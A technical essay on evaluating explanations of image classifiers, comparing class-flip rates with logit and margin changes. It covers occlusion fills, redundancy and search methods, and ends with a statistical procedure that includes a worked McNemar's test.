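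The average conceals large differences between features. This table gives the results for the larger blocks.

| Main content of the region | Logit fall | Margin fall | Confidence fall | Flip rate | Flip rate, random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (covers under the wing) | 5.846 | 6.294 | 0.590 | 54% | 6% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 4.765 | 4.795 | 0.438 | 38% | 10% |
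| Dash 8 landing-gear struts | 5.644 | 5.401 | 0.426 | 24% | 2% |
| Boeing 747 wings and engines | 4.629 | 4.622 | 0.300 | 22% | 2% |
| Business-jet windows | 4.221 | 5.088 | 0.321 | 16% | 6% |
| Airliner windows | 3.925 | 4.009 | 0.198 | 12% | 6% |
| Biplane struts | 2.691 | 3.371 | 0.162 | 6% | 2% |
| Boeing 737 rear landing gear | 4.303 | 5.693 | 0.139 | 4% | 2% |

Blurring the Boeing 737 landing gear caused the second-largest fall in margin, 5.693, but changed the class in only two of 50 cases, the lowest flip rate. Blurring cockpits reduced the margin by less, 4.795, but changed the class in 19 of 50. The fall in the logit did not predict the flip rate either, since falls of 4.2 to 4.8 went with flip rates from 4% to 38%.

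Across the eight features, the rank correlation with the flip rate is 0.98 for the fall in confidence, 0.83 for the fall in the logit and only 0.38 for the fall in the margin. Whether a margin drop flips an image depends on that image's starting margin. The average drop doesn't account for starting margins, which can differ between features because each feature has its own set of images.

Sharma does not report the starting margins, but the results of the smaller blur give a rough estimate. Blurring the single landing-gear patch lowered the margin by 1.395 and the true class's probability by only 0.002. If only one other class has an appreciable probability, the true class's probability at margin $m$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The two falls then imply a starting margin of roughly 7, more than the 5.693 that the larger blur removed. For cockpits, a margin fall of 0.683 and a probability fall of 0.034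 imply a starting margin of roughly 3, less than the 4.795 that the larger blur removed.

The estimate is too simple because it treats 50 different cases as one typical image. It would predict a flip for every cockpit, but only 38% flipped. Still, it gives the right order and explains why the fall in confidence followed the flip rate so closely. Confidence barely moves while a class has a large lead, so a fall in confidence partly reflects the starting margin. The landing gear also accounts for most of the weakness in the margin's rank correlation with the flip rate. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.38 to 0.82.

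### Removing internal features

Some studies remove features inside the network and leave the image unchanged. Their results show how the measures behave but cannot establish which part of a photograph a classifier relies on.

Sharma set each of the same eight features to zero, either at its strongest position in the 7×7 grid or at all 49 positions. Removing a feature everywhere lowered the true class's logit by 0.098 and the margin by 0.113 on average. Removing a random feature changed both by 0.001 or less. None of these removals changed the predicted class.

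Removing individual features changed the logit but flipped no classifications. Removing even the strongest feature lowered the margin by only 0.352, and a drop that size can flip only an image that was already close to a tie. Sharma concludes that no individual feature is decisive and that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features. The zero flip rate supports the first conclusion, but it doesn't show how many features would have to be removed to change the classifier's decisions.

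CLIP is a network that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) approximated CLIP's score for each class as a sum of contributions from 4,751 concepts, such as "a short beak". They removed several of the concepts with the largest contributions at once and recalculated the scores. They compared this with removing random concepts, using 5,000 photographs from 100 classes.

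| Concepts removed | Mean logit drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.0306 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.0816 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.1263 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.2256 | 16.9% |

Both measures rise with each step, and Ozdemir and colleagues present this as confirmation that the concepts cause the predictions. But the logit change has to rise, because the logit is a sum and each step subtracts more of its largest positive terms. The flips are better evidence because the calculation doesn't guarantee them, and removing ten random concepts changed only 1.4% of the predictions.

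When the number of concepts removed rose from one to ten, the logit drop became 7.4 times as large, but the flip rate became only 2.9 times as large. These averages are consistent with two explanations. The first removal may have flipped the closest decisions and left those with larger leads. Alternatively, removing a shared concept such as "a short beak" may lower the scores of many bird classes at once.

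The logit drops in this table are also much smaller than those for the aircraft, although the flip rates are similar. Ten concepts lowered the logit by 0.2256 and flipped 16.9% of predictions, while blurring business-jet windows lowered it by 4.221 and flipped 16%. The two networks' logits are on different scales, so the roughly 19-fold difference doesn't mean the windows mattered 19 times as much. Flip rates share a scale, but they also depend on the images and on how close the competing classes are.

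*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024), an earlier study, had already paired flips with a change in probability. The researchers based written explanations on a network's most influential neurons, here the learned filters of a ResNet18. To test the explanations, they had people read one and choose up to five neurons from a list of descriptions, then ran the network with those neurons masked. They compared their method with two others that write explanations without examining the classifier's neurons. In a separate test, people used white rectangles to cover the parts of the image that an explanation mentioned, up to half of the total area.

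| Source of the explanation | Neurons masked: flip rate | Neurons masked: probability drop | Image covered: flip rate | Image covered: probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 20% | 0.06 | 50% | 0.26 |
| NLX-GPT | 19% | 0.07 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues' method | 66% | 0.34 | 88% | 0.46 |

The new method ranked first on both measures in both tests. When the neurons were masked, it led the other methods by a little over threefold in flips and about fivefold in probability. The abstract describes the new method as three times more effective, which matches the result for flips.

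Wojciechowski and colleagues also found similar probability drops with very different flip rates. Covering the regions identified by Show, Attend and Tell lowered the probability by 0.26 and flipped 50% of predictions. Covering everything except the regions identified by their own method also lowered it by 0.26 but flipped 66%. Strong random noise lowered it by 0.255 and flipped 81%. The noise test used 500 photographs from ten selected classes, so differences in starting confidence could explain part of its higher flip rate. Noise may also have raised the scores of rival classes more than the white rectangles did.

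### How far starting margins explain the gap

Logit changes and class flips tend to rank interventions alike when a study applies all of them to the same images, as with the composition labels, the removal of CLIP concepts and the seal edits. The interventions then start from the same margins, so one that changes the logits more usually flips more decisions. Each aircraft feature was tested on a separate set of images, and the two measures ranked those features differently.

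The two measures can disagree even on the same images, however. In the xAiTrees comparison, two methods had the same total of reductions and flips on the same images, but their flip rates were 5% and 63%. That total, like the 98.3% in the whitening test, counts how often the score fell but doesn't measure how far.

Kalita and Singh compared each image's starting margin with the share of their six mild whole-image alterations that left its label unchanged. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 across combinations of network and dataset. Images with larger margins tended to keep their labels more often, but the margin left much of the variation unexplained.

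The type of alteration also affects how often predictions flip. On CIFAR-10, a small increase in contrast changed 2.5% of the predictions of Kalita and Singh's convolutional networks, while JPEG compression changed 21.7%. The images and networks were the same, so starting margins cannot account for that difference. The amount of change to the pixels does not explain it well either, since a small increase in brightness altered the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression but flipped only 2.8% of predictions.

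Starting margins could plausibly explain why 533 images kept their class in the whitening test, but this is untested. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the target class "ambulance" ranked first with a probability of only 11.47%. Whitening reduced this to 0.75% and moved the class to tenth place. If the 533 images had begun with much larger leads, the same fall in the target logit would not have changed their class. But their target logits might equally have fallen less, or the logits of competing classes might have fallen too.

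## When a class flip misleads

A researcher who finds a class flip usually wants to know whether the label depended on what the region contained. The label can flip without this dependence and can also stay the same despite it.

### Flips caused by the fill

Black squares can change an image's predicted label almost wherever they are placed. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16×16-pixel patches and blacked out the patches one after another. ResNet-50's predictions soon changed, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. It relabelled a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. When a random half of every image was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes,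 such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was probably classifying the pattern of black squares, which resembles a crossword grid.

This can make class flips useless for comparing explanations. Jain and colleagues ranked image regions using LIME explanations of three networks: the ResNet-50 under test, a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and a vision transformer. They also ranked regions at random. Blacking out the top regions changed the first network's predictions at about the same rate for all four rankings. A random control reveals this problem but doesn't fix it, because once blacking out random patches flips most predictions, blacking out important patches can't flip many more.

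A transformer processes an image as a list of patches, so a researcher can drop patches from the list without painting over anything. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept most of its predictions with large parts of the image missing. Dropping patches according to the transformer's own LIME explanations flipped more predictions than using the other three rankings. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also revealed differences between the rankings, but, as with ROAR, the retrained network was no longer the classifier being tested.

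The comparison between ResNet-50 and the transformer changes both the network and the method of removal. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept ResNet-50 and changed only the method of removal. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network alongside the image. Before each layer applies its filters, layer masking fills a narrow band just inside the hidden area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters do not respond to an artificial edge. It then discards every result that depends only on the hidden area.

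The table gives the area under the curve of ResNet-50's accuracy as more 16×16 patches are removed. A higher number means that the model stayed accurate with more patches missing.

| Removal method | Random order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Removing random patches with black or grey fill did more damage than removing the most relevant ones first, the opposite of what should happen if damage reflects relevance. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to shape, because relevant patches tend to lie together and leave one solid hole, while random ones leave a grid. Layer masking restored the expected order, and so did cutting the image along its own contours, even with black fill. This means square patches are part of the problem.

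Balasubramanian and Feizi also recorded the share of predictions that stayed the same and how similar each prediction was to the true label in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. ResNet-50 again did better on both measures with layer masking than with black or grey fill. The network and the hidden patches were the same, so many of the extra flips under black and grey must have come from the fill.

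A fill can also prevent a flip. If a researcher cuts out a pair of sunglasses along its outline and paints the hole black, the hole still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared ResNet-50's accuracy under the object's own mask with its accuracy after they cut the mask into four and moved the pieces to opposite corners. For sunglasses and obelisks, hiding the object itself reduced accuracy much less with black or grey fill than with layer masking. The opposite happened with the prairie grouse, which the network often labelled "black grouse" when the fill turned the bird black. The same fill can therefore hide a classifier's dependence on one object and exaggerate its dependence on another.

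Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, give an example in which changing only the colour used to hide parts of a photograph changes its label. The network Inception v3 had classified the full photograph as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they hid ten of its 11 segments by filling each with its own average colour, "Eskimo dog" stayed on top with 77%. When they filled the same ten segments with black, "Siberian husky" led with 59%, and "Eskimo dog" fell to 9%. It is hard to say which result to believe. The average colours may have removed too little, since they leave outlines in place and snow still looks like snow, and the black may have added evidence of its own.

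*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) reports a more recent case of this problem, in a transformer that had correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out patches of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the researchers left intact the central patches, which were the most likely to contain a tumour.

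They measured the drift by comparing how often the network predicted each class before and after masking, with 0 meaning no difference. On one set of medical images, the score was 0.170 for the unmodified transformer, 0.150 for a version that ignored masked patches (modelled on a remedy by Jain and colleagues), and 0.009 with their own correction, MCal. MCal leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear formula, $Wz + b$, to its logits $z$, fitted so that masked images get the same class as the intact ones. Its success suggests that much of the bias is a consistent shift in the logits towards certain classes.

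MCal may also suppress genuine flips. It is trained to predict the original class for every masked copy, even when the mask covers the tumour. The drift score would not show this, because it compares only overall class frequencies.

A fill that distorts the label does so by distorting the logits, so these problems are not a reason to go back to measuring single logits. Both measures need to be checked against matched random regions and with a second fill.

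### Doubtful images flip first

Suppose two photographs have margins of 1 and 6, and removing the same kind of region lowers each margin by 2. The confidence figures hold only if each photograph has a single serious rival class.

| | Doubtful photograph | Confident photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before and after | 1 → −1 | 6 → 4 |
| Confidence before and after | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.998 → 0.982 |
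| Class flip | Yes | No |

In both photographs, the removal divides the odds of the predicted class by about 7.4, so the loss of evidence is the same. But a flip count includes only the photograph whose predicted class changes.

Real margins can be much smaller than 1. Sokol and Flach contrast a prediction of 49% "Labrador retriever" and 48% "golden retriever" with one of 98% "Siberian husky". The difference between two classes' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin is at least 3.9 for the husky but only about 0.02 for the Labrador, small enough that almost any alteration could flip the class.

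The two photographs do differ in what a flip measures. When the region was removed, the high-confidence label stayed the same and the low-confidence label changed. But a flip does not measure how much evidence the region held. Treating it as if it did matters most when the regions come from different sets of images, as with the aircraft features.

Flips do have an advantage over margin drops for comparing networks whose logits are on different scales, such as CLIP and the aircraft classifier.

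### Two dogs in one picture

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of two dogs a logit of 9.0 for dog and 6.0 for wolf. Covering the left dog lowers the dog logit to 8.5, covering the right dog lowers it to 8.7, and covering both lowers it to 4.0. If the wolf logit stays at 6.0, only covering both dogs flips the class. A researcher who covers one region at a time might conclude that the classifier recognises the picture without using either dog.

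Changes in the dog logit are only slightly more informative than class flips. Covering one animal at a time lowers the logit by 0.5 and 0.3, which gives little indication that covering both lowers it by 5.0. If the logit depended only on the more typical of the two animals, covering the other would not change it at all.

The same difficulty arises in activation patching, a technique for studying language models in which researchers replace some of a network's internal responses with those from a run on different text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to produce an answer, so disabling one leaves the answer intact. Some components act as backups that become active only when another fails, but the compensation is usually incomplete. The paper cites a study in which backups restored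 about 70% of the lost contribution to the logit, leaving 30% detectable. A change in the logit can therefore reveal a partly redundant component even when the answer stays the same.

For an OR gate, they recommend the reverse experiment, which starts from a corrupted input and restores one component at a time. The counterpart for images is the inclusion test, which either dog could pass on its own.

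Another solution is to search for regions that flip the class when removed together. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, do this with an algorithm called SEDC. It looks for a set of segments $E$ that satisfies

$$C(I \setminus E) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad C(I \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every smaller set } E' \subsetneq E$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $I$ the image and $c$ its original class. In words, removing the whole set changes the class, but removing only part of it does not. The two dogs together form such a set.

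SEDC first removes each segment on its own. If no single removal flips the class, it starts with the one that lowered the class's score most and tries removing each of the other segments as well. It repeats this step until the class changes, returning to an earlier set of segments if that set now looks more promising. In a photograph of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments, it found two segments near the nose whose removal changed the label to "French bulldog".

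SEDC's search does not guarantee that every segment in the set is necessary. Vermeire and Martens tested it on 100 photographs of cats, and 96 of the sets had no smaller subset that flipped the class. Two did, and the other two, with 16 and 23 segments, were too large to check in the time allowed. They also tried removing the same number of segments from each image, choosing those that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. This changed the class in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. Both methods score each segment without showing how its importance depends on the others, so removing the top few may not change the class. SEDC's rate is 100% by design, because its search stops only when the class changes.

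SEDC does not fully solve the problem of the two dogs. It uses drops in the score to decide which segments to hide next, so if covering either dog alone leaves the score unchanged, the search has no reason to choose either one. It may then build a large set out of background segments. A flip from hiding 23 segments gives little evidence about any one of them, as with the flips from the Grad-CAM maps that hid nearly the whole image.

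In *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues relied less on single removals. They adapted BEN, a program that finds the combination of inputs that makes software fail. They divided each of 50 ImageNet photographs into at most about 25 segments and made a small number of test images, chosen so that every pair of segments appeared in all four combinations of hidden and visible. BEN treated a change of class as a failure and looked for the combination of segments that caused it.

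With VGG16, BEN found flipping sets for 44 of the 50 photographs, and 28 of those sets had at most two segments. It ran the network about 25 times per photograph. BEN stopped with an error on one of the other six. On the remaining five, none of the extra test images it generated changed the class, so it had no failures to learn from. These six cases show the limits of the search and do not mean that the labels were impossible to flip.

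The 44 successes are good evidence that hiding a few segments together often changes a label, but weaker evidence that those particular segments mattered. Chandrasekaran and colleagues filled the segments with black and did not test random sets of the same size. In their worked example, eight of the first 12 test images changed class before BEN had singled out any segments.

### A new breed or a maze

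A class-change rate counts every change of label equally. In the VGG16 test, the changes included "white stork" to "black stork", "tiger" to "Egyptian cat" and "Arabian camel" to "sarong". A flip may mean that the network has switched between two similar dog breeds, since ImageNet has many classes for them, or that it no longer classifies the image as an animal at all.

Jain and colleagues used WordNet to measure how close each new label was to the original. With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones. The transformer's new labels remained related, which suggests that it was still using the visible parts of the image. A researcher who sees a flip from "dog" to "maze" should therefore suspect that the fill caused it. A flip from one breed to another may mean that the covered region held a detail that distinguishes the two breeds.

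But distance in meaning is only a rough guide. The label changed from white stork to black stork after the researchers blackened one segment, so the black fill may well have caused the flip even though the two birds are close relatives. A distant label can also be reasonable. When Vermeire and Martens removed part of a warplane from an image, the new label was "wing", which is a different kind of thing from an aircraft but sensibly describes what was left.

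Grouping the classes can help when the researcher cares only about the broader category. In Sokol and Flach's example with black fill, the three most probable classes were Siberian husky at 59%, chihuahua at 17% and Eskimo dog at 9%. The fill changed the predicted breed, but the total probability for dogs was still at least 85%.

A researcher can also choose the new class in advance with SEDC-T, a version of SEDC that removes segments until the classifier predicts that class. For a photograph labelled "military uniform", SEDC removed the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck, and the label became "mask". With "suit" as the target, SEDC-T removed the name tag, ribbons and buttons. With "bow tie" as the target, it removed the ribbons and a button and left the bow tie visible. The regions a decision depends on can therefore vary with the alternative class, and a flip rate doesn't show this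 variation if it is reported without the new labels.

### The cost of a yes-or-no outcome

Replacing a measurement with a yes-or-no result has a known statistical cost. Suppose that the margins after a removal follow a normal distribution across images, and that a share $p$ of them fall below zero and so count as flips. A researcher wants to detect a small difference between the tested regions and the control regions. Compared with averaging the margins, counting flips has an efficiency of

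$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $z$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $p$ below it, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. If half the images flip, this equals $2/\pi$, or about 64%. Flips from 100 images then carry about as much information as margins from 64. *Checking assumptions*, an article on research methods in the health sciences, gives the same cost for splitting a variable at its median, which it equates to discarding 36% of the data.

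Counting flips instead of measuring logit changes loses more efficiency when flips are rare. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* notes that splitting a variable weakens the measured effect more as the cut moves away from the mean. By the formula above, efficiency is about 51% when 22% of images flip, as with Sharma's larger blurs, and about 10% when 1.5% flip, as with the single patches. At the lower rate, a researcher counting flips would need roughly ten times as many images to detect the same difference as one measuring logit changes.

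These figures depend on the normal distribution. When a few images have extreme margins, counting flips can be more efficient, because those images can dominate an average but each counts only once in a flip rate.

A class flip splits the margin at zero, where the classifier's label changes, so the usual complaint that splitting a variable requires an arbitrary cut does not apply. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a set of guidelines for cancer research, says that doctors need categories to make decisions but statistical analysis does not require them. By the same reasoning, a researcher can report flips because they are the outcome of interest and still use margins to test for a difference.

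Some researchers track logits without counting class flips. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) explain the predictions of Mamba models, a type of network designed for long sequences, including one that classifies images. They alter an input feature by feature, from most to least relevant and then in reverse order, and track the logit of the predicted class. They use "flipping" to mean altering features, not a change of class.

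Their score is the area between the two curves. On ImageNet, their method scored 4.715, the next best 2.676 and a random order −0.001. The random score is close to zero because any fall that occurs regardless of the order cancels out. This removes some of the general decline that makes a single logit hard to interpret, but the score still leaves out the rival classes.

Research on activation patching makes a more explicit case for continuous measures. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) tests sentences where a language model must choose between two names. It reports how often a patch changes the chosen name and how much the patch reduces the difference between the two names' logits, and argues that the reduction in logit difference better reflects the patch's success. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a network and accept yes-or-no measures for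 confirming a hypothesis. This fits usual practice, since researchers usually explore by patching one component at a time, which may be too little to change an answer, and confirm by patching many at once.

However, these researchers usually favour a difference between logits, which is close to the margin. The reason, according to *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), is that a component may support the correct answer to a multiple-choice question by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, much as the collar supports "dog" by lowering the wolf logit. The study therefore compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change across all four options, and separately checks whether the correct answer ranks first.

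Two continuous measures can also give different results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both probability and logit difference in the same experiments, and found that the last token (a word or part of a word) of a sentence's subject appeared more important when measured by probability.

### How much of the claim survives

A flip is still stronger evidence that a removal affected the decision than a fall in one logit is. The objections do not change the condition for a flip, and two of them, the effects of fills and redundancy, also apply to logits.

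An unchanged label is weaker evidence than a class flip. It shows that this particular removal did not change the decision, but it is poor evidence that the removed region was irrelevant. A classifier that was using the region can still keep its label if it started with a large margin, if removing one dog leaves another in the image, or if the removal leaves a black hole in the shape of the missing object.

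Flips remain less informative than margin drops, but they do not depend on the scale of the logits. A researcher who records the new label also gets an indication of whether the classifier has moved to a plausible alternative or is reacting to the fill.

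## How to combine the two kinds of evidence

Researchers have combined class flips with score changes by ranking methods on flips first, by reporting both measures side by side, and by measuring how much of an image has to change before the class flips.

### Flips first, reductions second

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues rank explanation methods by the class-change rate (Ch.) and break ties with the share of images that keep their class but have a reduced output (Same). This ranking puts evidence about the decision first and avoids having to decide how many reductions count as much as one flip.

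Averaging the two measures can hide which of them changed. Kalita and Singh average the share of alterations that keep the label with one minus the mean change in confidence. The score is 0.917 if one of six alterations flips the label and confidence stays the same, but also if no alteration flips the label and confidence changes by 0.167 on average. They therefore always report both components with the combined score.

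The drawback of the ranking rule is that the smallest difference in flips outweighs any difference in reductions. On the cat and dog photographs with VGG-16, Ms-IV ranks above Occlusion because its Ch. is 0.06 and Occlusion's is 0.05, a difference of about five images out of 512, even though Occlusion lowered the output without a flip on about 87 more images. The tie-break can be just as sensitive to small differences. LIME and Grad-CAM both have a Ch. of 0.07, and LIME ranks higher because its Same is 0.83 and Grad-CAM's is 0.82, which is also a difference of about five images.

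The rule also sets no limit on how much of an image a method may hide, which let Grad-CAM come first on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 after covering nearly all of most images. Ranking by flips is reasonable when the methods hide equal areas of the same images and the difference in flips is too large to be chance. Both conditions are inferred from these failures and are not part of the published rule.

### Both measures side by side

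Reporting flips and margin changes separately keeps information that a ranking or an average discards. The margin is better for this than a single logit because the class flips when the margin falls to zero or below.

When a study reports only scores, readers often can't work out whether the predicted class changed. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) use a language model in *OCCAM* to name the things in a photograph, a second model to outline each one and a third to paint it out. With ResNet-50, removing the most influential item in each image lowered confidence in the original class by 93.89% on average, compared with 84.14% for an earlier method. They interpret this measure as showing whether a method finds the most "decision-critical" concept. But if confidence in a class starts at 0.99 and falls by 93.89%, it is still about 0.06, which can be the highest probability when there are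 many classes.

For CLIP and similar networks, Russo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Removing one influential concept reduced the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 69% to 23%. An image that goes from right to wrong has changed class, so at least 46% of the images flipped. The flip rate may be higher, because a change from one wrong label to another does not affect accuracy.

Reporting the two measures side by side does not show which method is better when the measures disagree. If one method scores better on flips and another on margin drops, the cause could be different starting margins, different areas or a few extreme images, and the two averages are not enough to tell which.

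### How much has to change before the class flips

A third approach measures how much alteration it takes to flip the class, for example by counting the features removed, as in the DFKI catalogue.

*On Thin Ice* used a similar search on a seal detector. The search blacked out segments one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the detection's confidence most, until the confidence fell below 0.5. It succeeded on 40 of 76 images, with an average of 1.3 segments covering 0.52% of the image. A drop below 0.5 from blacking out such a small area is good evidence that the detector relied on what was there.

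A failed search produces no value, so the average covers only the successes. The study reports a 100% flip rate for black masking and presents this as better than the 97.33% for a background-coloured fill. The 100% appears to include only the 40 successful images. If the other 36 count as failures, the rate is 52.6%.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, approach the problem from the other direction. They keep the pixels in the explanation fixed and alter the rest of the image until the class flips. If the explanation contains what the classifier relies on, this should be difficult. The c-Eval of an explanation $E$ is the size of the smallest alteration that works:

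$$c(E) = \min_{\delta}\, \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x) \;\text{ and }\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every pixel } i \in E$$

A higher value is better. To estimate it, they adapted an adversarial attack so that it changes only the pixels outside the explanation.

A simple classifier shows how c-Eval relates to the margin. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the predicted class has one serious rival. Let $w$ be the difference between the two classes' weights and $w_{\text{out}}$ the part of it that belongs to pixels outside $E$. The cheapest way to remove a margin $m$ is to change each available pixel in proportion to its weight, which gives

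$$c(E) = \frac{m}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert_2}, \qquad \frac{c(E)}{c(\varnothing)} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert_2}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert_2}$$

where $c(\varnothing)$ is the value with no pixels protected. The raw score is proportional to the starting margin, so the same explanation scores higher on a confident photograph. Vu and colleagues divide by $c(\varnothing)$ in some experiments to make images comparable, and in this classifier the division cancels the margin completely. If the protected pixels hold 36% of the squared weight, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{0.64}$, or 1.25.

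The ratio depends on the weights but not on the pixel values, so a blank patch would score as well as a dog's face if the classifier gave both areas the same weights. The effect of removing a region does depend on its content, because the margin changes by the weights multiplied by the difference between the original pixels and the fill. A high c-Eval shows that it is hard to change the decision with small alterations to the rest of the image, but not that removing the explained region would change it.

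The c-Eval score also depends on the attack. For a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, a LIME explanation covering about 10% of the pixels scored 0.6297, and a plain square of the same size in the centre scored 0.6154. Two faster attacks gave the LIME explanation 0.9804 and 1.3120. The square scored at most about 2% lower than LIME under each attack, while changing the attack could double the score. An attack may also miss a smaller alteration that flips the class, so each result is an upper limit on the true c-Eval.

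Protecting more pixels can never lower the true c-Eval value, so Vu and colleagues compare only explanations of similar size, usually 10% of the image. Another option is to plot c-Eval against explanation size. In the published version of *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), such a plot for LIME levelled off after about 20 of 100 segments, which suggests that this is a sensible size for that explanation.

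Of the three approaches, reporting class flips and margin changes side by side best supports a claim about a particular region. Both are measured from the same removal of that region, and the margin change has a value for every image. A c-Eval score can supplement them.

### A procedure for one evaluation

Some of the following steps have published precedents and others are inferences from the condition for a flip and the known problems with fills.

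1. Save all the logits for the intact image and every altered copy, and keep the records linked by image. Sharma already takes logits, margins, probabilities and flips from the same runs. Saving the full list is an inference, since it allows a researcher to compute any of these measures later and to see which class won.

2. Sort the images into groups by starting margin, such as thirds, before removing anything, and report the class-change rate for each group. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins in their study of whole-image alterations. Using the same grouping for region removal is an inference from their inequality. It shows whether the flips come only from images that were already close to a tie.

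3. Remove the tested region and, separately, random regions of the same area from the same image. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco calculated confidence intervals for their random deletions by resampling the 1,000 image averages. This is the right unit, because 20 deletions from one photograph are not 20 independent results. Matching the shape as well as the area is an inference from the damage that solid patches do compared with scattered pixels.

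4. Repeat both removals with several fills. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared four on breast MRI scans: black, white, the lowest intensity in each scan, and a method that suppresses the chosen patches inside a transformer's attention calculation. Treating a result that appears with only one fill as weak evidence is an inference from the way fills can cause or prevent flips.

5. Report the excess class-change rate, the average margin change over all images, the area removed and an inclusion test, which keeps only the chosen region. Russo and colleagues give area as a percentage of the image, which exposes oversized regions, and the inclusion test comes from Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues. Subtracting the random flips and averaging the margin over every image are inferences.

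Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give a two-class example that shows why the records have to stay linked. Two images of the same class have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for that class before an alteration, and the two values afterwards are 0.6 and 0.2. If the 0.9 became 0.6, the image that kept its class lost 0.3. If the 0.9 became 0.2, the other image kept its class and its probability stayed at 0.6. Without the links, both cases give the same two lists of probabilities.

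The random control is still necessary after a check on the quality of the fill. Russo and colleagues compared their edited images with the originals using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far two sets of images differ in a network's internal features. The distances were 0.76 and 1.20 on two datasets, and they concluded that artefacts did not cause the falls in confidence. But the distance describes whole sets, so it can miss an artefact that affects the decision on particular images.

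### An invented example with 200 images

Suppose a researcher tests whether a classifier relies on dogs' faces by covering the face in each of 200 photographs, then covering one matched random region in each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Face covered | Random region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit falls | 190 (95%) | 176 (88%) |
| Class flips | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |

The logit fell for 190 photographs, but it also fell for 176 with the patch on a random region, so most of the 190 falls would probably have happened wherever the patch went. Only 60 photographs flipped class, so at least 130 of the 190 kept theirs.

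The excess class-change rate is 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points. To test whether this could be chance, the researcher needs to know which photographs flipped:

| | Flips with random region covered | Keeps class with random region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Flips with face covered | 15 | 45 |
| Keeps class with face covered | 5 | 135 |

The evidence for comparing the two removals comes from the 50 photographs that flipped under only one of them. Of these, 45 flipped only when the face was covered and 5 only when the random region was. The 15 that flipped both times are weak evidence about faces in particular, because they may have started close to a tie or the fill may have changed their label. The 135 that never flipped do not help to separate the two removals either.

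McNemar's test, a standard test for matched yes-or-no outcomes from 1947, uses exactly these 50. If faces mattered no more than random regions, each photograph would be equally likely to fall on either side, so about 25 would be expected on each. With $b = 45$ and $c = 5$, the statistic without continuity correction is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(45-5)^2}{45+5} = \frac{1600}{50} = 32$$

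By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 32 less than once in ten million. It measures the strength of the evidence against chance, not the size of the effect, which is the excess of 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26.

Some of the 45 flips may not be due to the face. Five photographs flipped only under the random region, so a similar number may have flipped under the face patch for incidental reasons. Subtracting five gives 40, which is a better estimate of the flips due to the face than 45, and far better than the raw count of 60.

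The same test requires linked records for the logit falls. Without them, we know only that the logit must have fallen both times for between 166 and 176 photographs, so the test statistic could be anywhere from 5.8 to 14. Even 5.8 would be unlikely by chance, so the logits give some evidence that faces matter more than random regions. But the difference is only seven percentage points, and it concerns the dog score rather than the classifier's decision.

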